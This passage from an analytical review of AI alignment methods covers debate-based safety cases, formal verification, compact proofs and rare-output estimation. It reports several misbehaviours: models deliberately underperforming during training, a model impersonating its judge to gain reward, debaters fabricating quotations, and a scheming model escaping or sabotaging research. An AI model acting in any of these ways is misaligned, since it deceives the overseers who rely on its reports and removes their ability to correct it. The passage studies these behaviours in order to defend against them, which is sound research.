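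The table breaks the argument into links. An "exhaustive debate" explores every argument and counterargument, and a judge rules on every branch. It would have far too many branches to run in practice, so the actual debate follows a single branch and is supposed to reach the same verdict.

| Link | Support in the sketch | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play the honest equilibrium | Prover-estimator theorem | Proof |
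| Training has stopped improving the debaters | Diminishing returns from more training | Experiment |
| They stopped close to the best possible play | Results about much simpler games | Hope |
| Neither debater held back during training | No reliable method yet | Hope |
| A real debate agrees with an exhaustive one | The theorem, if arguments are stable | Proof, plus hope about stability |
| An exhaustive debate would mostly reach the truth | Theory, and future trials with human judges | Mostly hope |
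| Errors stay rare after release | Continued training | Proof, if the earlier links hold |
| Rare errors can't cause serious harm | Isolation of the datacentre and threat modelling | Expert judgement |

Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for stability blank and call their view that holding back is the main obstacle to reaching equilibrium "mostly a hunch". They conclude that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques".

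The link between exhaustive debate and truth may be the hardest to repair, because better training wouldn't help. Alice could use a word in different senses in different subclaims. If judges see only the ends of branches, each may approve a statement that is true in the sense used there, and nobody notices that the whole argument is invalid. Debate can also fail to support a true claim. An experienced researcher may rightly sense that a project will fail without being able to break that judgement into checkable steps.

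The specification is also narrow, since "honest" here means giving correct answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who follow the rules honestly can still disclose information in the transcript that they shouldn't. Buhl and colleagues themselves list the step from honest answers to aligned actions as an open problem.

### What a bound on average error can cover

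If every earlier step in the argument holds, the trained model is wrong on at most a small fraction ε′ of questions like those it trained on. But the questions in real use may differ, and a model could behave well only until training stops. In the sketch, the developer therefore keeps training the model after release, using debate to assess every answer and action and retraining after every k answers or actions.

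Let D be the most damage that one decision can do and T the number of decisions. Leaving out constants, the total loss compared with a fully aligned system is then at most

D × (k√T + ε′T)

Dividing by T gives an average loss per decision of D × (k/√T + ε′). The k/√T term comes from mistakes made before retraining catches up, and it shrinks as T grows. With k = 100, it is 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million. The ε′ term does not shrink, so if it is 1%, a million decisions can include 10,000 that each do the maximum damage.

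A company can accept that if D is an afternoon of wasted computing. It can't accept even one such decision if D is the model's escape, which retraining won't undo. The argument therefore works only in "low-stakes" settings, where it takes many bad actions to do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues think the most dangerous systems probably won't meet this condition, but they hope that earlier systems will and could do some of the alignment research that later ones require.

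Even in a low-stakes setting, the distribution of errors matters. Suppose each run of the datacentre involves 1,000 actions, 1% of actions are bad, and successful sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If errors were independent, fewer than one run in a million would contain that many. But a limit on the average error rate doesn't make errors independent. Over 1,000 runs, the same 1% would allow ten runs in which every action is bad, just as average leakage can be low while a few people's records are completely exposed.

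The sketch includes some protection against this. The company resets the datacentre between runs so that the model can't build on earlier sabotage, and it uses a paper only if it passes several debates in a row. Those debates provide less assurance than the same number of independent checks, because a false claim that exploits a weakness of the judge in one debate will probably do so in the others. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that separate copies of a model might coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike.

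### Models that hold back during training

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model tries and is rewarded for. If Bob never tries the counterargument that would expose Alice's lies, training can't reinforce it. The rewards then level off, and training seems to have reached an equilibrium even though a better strategy exists. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and it is like failing a test on purpose, but during training.

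Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to check whether a model is passing up reward. Developers could sample many answers from a weaker model they trust, keep the best, and check that the suspected model does at least as well. They could train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. They could also freeze Alice and keep training Bob, to see whether Alice's reward falls. None of these works reliably yet, and the team expects developers will need new ways of examining a model's internals. One attraction of the approach is that developers don't have to define scheming, because they only have to show that the model isn't passing up a substantial reward.

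The first experiments are discouraging. Brown, Kirch and colleagues built models that deliberately did badly on one topic, then trained them in debate-like settings. Weaker judges made this behaviour slower to remove in one experiment, and longer debates made it slower to remove in another. Even training with a judge that never made a mistake removed it only slowly, though the model was still improving when training ended. In the experiment with longer debates, the models were bad at underperforming and judges usually penalised them for it. They still recovered slowly, because what they learned on other topics stopped carrying over to the topic they had been told to fail.

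These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers didn't test realistic countermeasures. But debate is meant to let a weak judge supervise a stronger model, often over many rounds, and the habit lasted longest under those conditions.

### Experiments with debate training and its judges

The best result so far comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and a weaker model that couldn't see the correct answer judged whether Alice's was right.

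When they trained Alice without Bob, it learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and its accuracy declined after an early peak. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who has no correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

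The result depended on limiting Bob to at most 150 words. Without the limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. When they deliberately weakened the judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often accepted them. In another test, they rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth. Bob improved slowly, although separate training showed it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. This is evidence against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least with judges this weak.

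They also instructed the debaters to mislead the judge, and training mostly overrode the instruction to Alice. As they acknowledge, this is a relatively mild test, because a model following a prompt has no aim of its own to protect. The theorem doesn't cover any of these experiments either, because Bob criticised whole solutions instead of estimating probabilities for subclaims.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried the prover-estimator protocol on questions about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's reward was mostly negative, and the subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training, and say it isn't merely due to small scale.

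Their evidence doesn't establish that. The main experiments used a model with 1 billion parameters and the largest used one with 8 billion, far smaller than current leading models. The prover hardly changed during training, so the experiment didn't test what a skilled prover would do. They also trained the estimator on correct labels rather than on the reward that the theorem assumes. They do show that an equilibrium can exist in theory without training getting close to it. The sketch relies only on results about simpler games to argue that training would approach an equilibrium.

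Other experiments tested the judges without training the debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one side, right or wrong, made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave the best result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

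The improvement is real, but guessing would give 50%, so a judge who is right 57.6% of the time provides a very noisy training signal. Random mistakes average out over many debates, but a debater can learn to exploit consistent ones. AI judges, which the sketch needs because people can't judge every debate, had mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

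*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests a reason for such differences. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### What a failed attack on the training would add

The theorem assumes that the debaters are at equilibrium, so a developer needs other evidence that training has reached it. One source of evidence is to have attackers search for a strategy that would give either debater a higher reward than its current one. If they find one, training has not reached equilibrium. Such a strategy is a much clearer target than scheming, because attackers can measure reward and don't have to interpret a model's motives, so false alarms should be rare.

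If the attack fails, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the attack finds a better strategy when one exists. Developers could estimate this rate on models with planted flaws, like those of Brown, Kirch and colleagues, though such flaws may not resemble natural ones.

The theorem also determines how small an improvement the attackers must detect. In the earlier example with ρ = 4 and depth 5, the players must be within about 1 in 400,000 of their best payoff. If payoffs typically vary by 0.1 between debates, measuring a difference that small takes more than a billion debates. With ρ = 2 and depth 2, the tolerance is 1 in 800, and tens of thousands of debates would be enough. A failed attack can therefore support the theorem's assumptions quite well for short, robust arguments, but hardly at all for the long, delicate ones that people most want help judging.

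The choice of attacker also matters. The developer could use another copy of the same model, trained further against a frozen opponent, but a model that held back in training could hold back in the attack too. Using a weaker model that the developer trusts avoids this problem, but that model may miss strategies that only the stronger model could find.

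## Proposals to prove AI systems safe

The debate argument depends on how training went, which developers find hard to check. Some researchers would rather prove what an AI system can do to its surroundings, regardless of its training and aims. Others study the trained network and try to prove or carefully estimate how often it will fail.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the formal-guarantee approach its usual name. The team of 17 includes the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In their scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least puts an upper limit on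 the probability that the system violates it.

Suppose a water company lets a neural network control the pump that empties a storage tank. The specification is that the water stays between 1 and 10 metres deep, because the tank overflows above 10 and the pump burns out below 1. According to the world model, the inflow w raises the water by 0 to 0.3 metres a minute, and the pump lowers it by an amount u of up to 0.5 metres. A depth of h therefore becomes h + w − u a minute later. The model doesn't try to predict w and only limits its range. (Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way, as a set of possible behaviours.)

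The verifier checks each action before the pump carries it out, and allows the network to remove u only if

h + 0.3 − u ≤ 10 and h − u ≥ 1

The first condition covers the heaviest inflow and the second covers no inflow. If the depth starts within the limits, any allowed action keeps it there for the next minute, and the same argument applies to every minute after that. There is always an allowed action. At 9.9 metres, for example, the pump must remove at least 0.2 metres, which it can do. The proof makes no assumption about the network, so it holds even if the network is enormous, badly trained or built by an enemy.

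But a storm that adds 0.6 metres a minute will make the tank overflow even with the pump at full power. A faulty depth gauge makes the checks meaningless. And because the specification doesn't cover where the pumped water goes, the network could satisfy it while flooding the road outside.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can account for doubts about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million per minute, the water company has only 59% confidence in the guarantee over a year. For 99% confidence, ε must be about one in 52 million. By the rule of three, supporting that figure from past records alone would require almost 300 years of records with no violations of the model. Engineers can get stronger evidence by studying the river and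 the pipes, but the guarantee is never more reliable than their evidence for the world model.

The team also recommends monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong, such as an inflow above 0.3 metres, and switching to a simple backup when they appear. The reactor engineers' second channel has a similar purpose.

### Why some researchers want proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest claims for this approach in *Provably safe systems*, writing that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". Future AI could find attacks that everyone has missed so far, as current models did in cryptography this year, but a correct theorem holds against every attacker its assumptions cover.

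Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so people can let an AI they don't trust write both a program and its proof. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk, puts the length of a proof checker at just 300 lines of Python. This is a real advantage over testing a model for scheming. A schemer can behave well whenever it suspects a test, but it can't get a false theorem past a sound checker. (The Lean bug of July 2026 shows why "sound" matters.)

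Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to turn what large neural networks have learned into ordinary programs that come with proofs of safety, and they want chips that run only those programs. They don't expect anyone to prove much about the networks themselves. One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus and release it with drones. In their scheme, the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each work only if given a proof of safety.

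AI has made the programming part of this plan much more realistic. Tegmark reported in November 2025 that models could write code with a valid proof for 82% of tasks in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His team was using the method to build a verified version of the messaging app Signal.

Dalrymple and colleagues point to bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, because engineers use theory to estimate the load on a bridge, not to prove that it will stand. They also add a safety margin and learn from bridges that fail.

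### Objections about the physical world

Andrew Dickson makes the most detailed case against these proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a complete symbolic description of a physical machine in its surroundings. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 ruled out certain failures caused by bugs, but it proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

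In the discussion below Dickson's essay, Omohundro answered that physicists do have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so nobody has to verify an arbitrary machine. The second point is good, and the water tank shows how a simple check can make a complicated controller safe. The first point helps much less. Other participants replied that engineers' working models rely heavily on measurement, and that nobody can calculate from basic physics how most things behave.

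Harm to people is hard to model. Tegmark and Omohundro want a DNA synthesiser to require proof that a sequence is safe for humans. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

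One reader objected that Dickson had attacked an exaggerated version of the idea, since Dalrymple and colleagues also propose synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such synthesisers are much more feasible, because a program can compare each order with a list of those pathogens. But they could still make a new virus that isn't on the list, which is the main fear about AI-designed pathogens. Dickson's criticism does apply to another part of the plan, an AI that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit.

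Another participant explained why the same difficulty arises even in pure software. Programmers can prove that their own program has no memory errors, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to prove that it will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database, they would need a description of every other system the program might reach and of every way each could fail. Alignment is mostly about whether a system will harm the world, and proving that it won't is therefore much harder than proving that the system itself is safe from outside harm.

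Omohundro replied that his aim is to protect infrastructure from AI attacks. That aim is more modest than the 2023 paper's, which suggests that people could require an AI never to lie, escape or invent bioweapons. He also accepts that every security proof holds only against a stated class of attackers. One of his examples is Rowhammer, an attack that reads a computer's memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows. A proof about the program alone wouldn't rule it out, because the fault is in the physics of the chip.

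Even a correct proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily confirm that a synthesiser's circuits match the proof, and that the user of an online chatbot can't check at all. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to solve this with hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering, but someone would still have to inspect how the manufacturer built it.

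Dalrymple and colleagues answer objections about the world model by arguing that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that theirs at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is true, and it makes the assumptions easier to criticise. But a test in the real world doesn't need a complete model, because testers can observe the consequences directly. They only have to assume that later use will resemble the test. That assumption fails badly against a schemer, but for ordinary faults it is often easier to defend than a model of human biology.

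A bet on a much simpler device gives some idea of how hard the physical part is. In their July 2024 essay *Provably Safe AI*, Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested designing a mechanical lock and proving that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet against it at odds of up to 10 to 1. A supporter of the idea accepted, and will win if a verified design and at least three working copies exist by the end of 2026 and experts then try to pick the lock and fail by the end of 2027. The supporter later put the chance of winning below 10% because no relevant project had started. Both sides evidently wanted a failed attack as well as a proof before calling the lock unpickable.

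### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, who was lead author on the 2024 paper, and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could control things like power grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper", a verifier that checks each output.

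Dalrymple has since cancelled the programme's competition for a team to develop specialised AI. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and chose cybersecurity as the main application.

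The new director, Nora Ammann, also writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that the speed of progress has disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

So far the programme has produced mainly research and unfinished tools. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the chains, and is now trying to apply the models with industrial partners. ARIA is also giving £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure, including code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. The programme page describes no finished system that controls a physical process under a guarantee.

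ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and the lack of political agreement, so none of this shows that the original idea can't work. But the programme has postponed the hardest part, modelling the physical world, and turned to a field where proofs already have a good record. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a manned helicopter.

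ARIA plans to combine the two kinds of evidence in the same way. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice *ARIA*, teams in the latest round will work in eight-week cycles, and a central red team will attack each verified system. Such attacks are most useful for testing what the proof does not cover, such as whether the specification left out something an attacker wants.

### Compact proofs about a small network

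Robustness certificates prove some things about a trained network directly, but mostly about how it responds to small changes to one input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues wanted to prove how often a network gives the right answer over all its inputs. They studied tiny one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of K numbers.

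The obvious way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the length of the input. If each input is a sequence of numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million inputs of length four and 281 trillion of length eight.

Understanding how the network works allows a shorter proof. A transformer layer gives each input number a weight, called attention, and adds up the numbers' contributions to the answer, scaled by those weights. Suppose the network gives larger numbers much more attention and then copies the number that gets the most. Researchers can first calculate, for each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers, how much more attention one gets than the other. They can then calculate another 4,096 values for how much each number supports each of the 64 possible answers.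 Finally, they assume that the smaller numbers interfere as much as possible. If the largest number still determines the answer, the network is right on a whole family of inputs, and nobody has to run it on them to check.

A short proof usually establishes a lower accuracy than running the network on every input would. If the worst case for a group of inputs is too bad to rule out an error, the proof must count the whole group as possible errors, even if the network gets most of them right. The proved accuracy is therefore a lower limit on the network's actual accuracy. Gross and colleagues found that better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs and tighter limits.

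With compact proofs, a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false, because the verifying program checks the explanation against the network's actual weights. This makes them a useful way to test explanations from interpretability research, which are often hard to check. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses compact proofs mainly as such a test.

The method has a serious problem as a route to guarantees for large models, one that Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Training leaves small irregularities in the weights that follow no pattern, so no explanation can summarise them. Suppose 10,000 of them each shift the result by 0.001. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 0.1. A proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives a total of 10. Over many layers, this allowance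 soon becomes so large that the proof establishes nothing.

The 2024 networks also lacked two standard parts of a modern transformer, and the team couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying. Follow-up work applied the method to small networks that had learned a harder task, combining the elements of a mathematical group, but this is still far simpler than what a chatbot does.

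### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might do better to assume that the leftover errors are typical rather than worst-case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has worked on this idea for years, looking for ways to estimate a network's behaviour from its internals without a full proof.

Suppose a program scrambles each input into a 40-bit code and misbehaves if the code equals one secret value. Random tests will almost certainly miss the misbehaviour, and a search can't approach the secret value step by step, because similar inputs have unrelated codes. But someone who reads the code and sees that the scrambling spreads inputs evenly can estimate that the program misbehaves on about one in a trillion inputs, without finding any of them. The estimate assumes that the scrambling has no hidden pattern that favours the secret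 value, so it isn't a proof.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, both at ARC, tested methods of this general kind on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They wanted to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]

where x is a random input from a known source, M is the model, and C is a rule that gives 1 for the unwanted output and 0 for anything else. In their experiments, the unwanted output was one particular token, which is a word or part of a word. Random testing can't tell a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20, because it almost always finds nothing in either case.

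One group of methods, importance sampling, chooses inputs that make the token more likely and then corrects the estimate for that choice. Suppose one in ten inputs from a search triggers the token, and each of those is 100 million times as common in the search as in the original source. The estimate is then 0.1 divided by 100 million, or one in a billion. If the search misses a whole class of inputs that trigger the token, the estimate will probably be too low.

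The other group, activation extrapolation, needs no successful example. It records the network's internal values on ordinary inputs, fits a bell curve or a similar distribution to them, and calculates how often the fitted distribution would produce the token. Suppose the token's score averages 12 points below the leading token's, and the gap has a standard deviation of 2. The gap must then close by six standard deviations for the token to win, which under a bell curve happens about once in a billion inputs. This estimate is very sensitive to the fit. If the standard deviation is really 2.4, the token wins about 290 times as often.

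Both groups of methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. The result is mixed for ARC's programme. It shows that estimates can be informative even when a test finds no failures, but importance sampling still searches for failures, so it would miss something like the secret code. Extrapolation is closer to ARC's goal, but it used only a rough statistical summary of the network's activity and little understanding of how the network works.

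A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), again estimates the chance that a particular token gets the highest score, for probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9. It splits the rare event into a series of less rare ones, so a probability of one in a billion can be the product of nine steps of one in ten. The method finds inputs that pass the first level, varies them to see how many pass the second, and so on. Each step needs only a moderate number of samples. This should work well if inputs that nearly trigger the token resemble inputs that do, but with a trigger like the secret code, there are no such intermediate inputs to find.

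The paper also proposes a better way to score estimates of rare events. Underestimating can mean missing a real danger, and overestimating wastes auditors' time, so a good score has to penalise both over a very wide range of probabilities.

An estimate like this can reveal a danger that a count of zero failures would miss, but it doesn't prove that the true probability is below any limit. Our confidence in it has to come from how accurate the method has been in cases where somebody can find the true probability. Wu and Hilton could check their methods against billions of samples because their models were small. Nobody can run that check with a large model and a much rarer event, so users have to hope that a method's accuracy carries over, as auditors who test their methods on planted flaws do. Like the rule of three, the estimate covers only inputs from the stated source, not ones an attacker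 chooses.

### Which alignment properties have a specification?

Both proofs and estimates need a precise statement of what counts as failure. ARC's methods use a rule, C, which is easy to write for a single token but not for "the model is scheming". The table shows roughly how far researchers have got with the properties people most often want.

| Property | Formal specification today |
|---|---|
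| A small change to an input leaves the answer the same | Yes, for a chosen measure of distance |
| The software around a model gives it no access without a valid key | Yes, for a stated class of attackers |
| A trained debater answers correctly | Yes, if human judgement defines "correct" and training reaches equilibrium |
| A model defers to people about what they want | In simplified games between one person and one machine |
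| An action harms nobody | Proposed definitions, which need a model of causes and a choice of what counts as harm |
| A model says what it believes | No, because nobody has an agreed way to read a network's beliefs |
| A model has no hidden aims | No |

Researchers can specify what a system does at a well-defined boundary, such as a network connection or a pump. They have much more trouble specifying its effects on people, and they can't yet specify a model's reasons for acting.

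Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from the network. A simpler substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, may match people's judgement in normal cases but fail once a capable system starts looking for ways around it.

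They offer two reasonable replies. Other approaches to alignment also need some statement of what to aim for, so the difficulty isn't special to proofs. Developers can also often avoid it by specifying the whole system rather than its parts. Nobody can define mathematically which images show a pedestrian, but engineers can require that a car never hit anything. Similarly, a company could prove that a model can't send data out of a datacentre instead of trying to prove that it has no hidden aims. That would be valuable, but a scheming model could still do other harm, such as putting a subtle mistake into the research it was asked to produce.

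Developers could also write the specification in logic but let a trained network decide what words like "harm" mean. Dalrymple and colleagues rank such specifications in the middle of their scale. A proof would then show that the system never does anything the network labels as harmful, but developers would have to test whether the labels are right. For scheming, they would also need examples of it to train the network on, and most of the clear examples they have come from models that researchers trained to misbehave.
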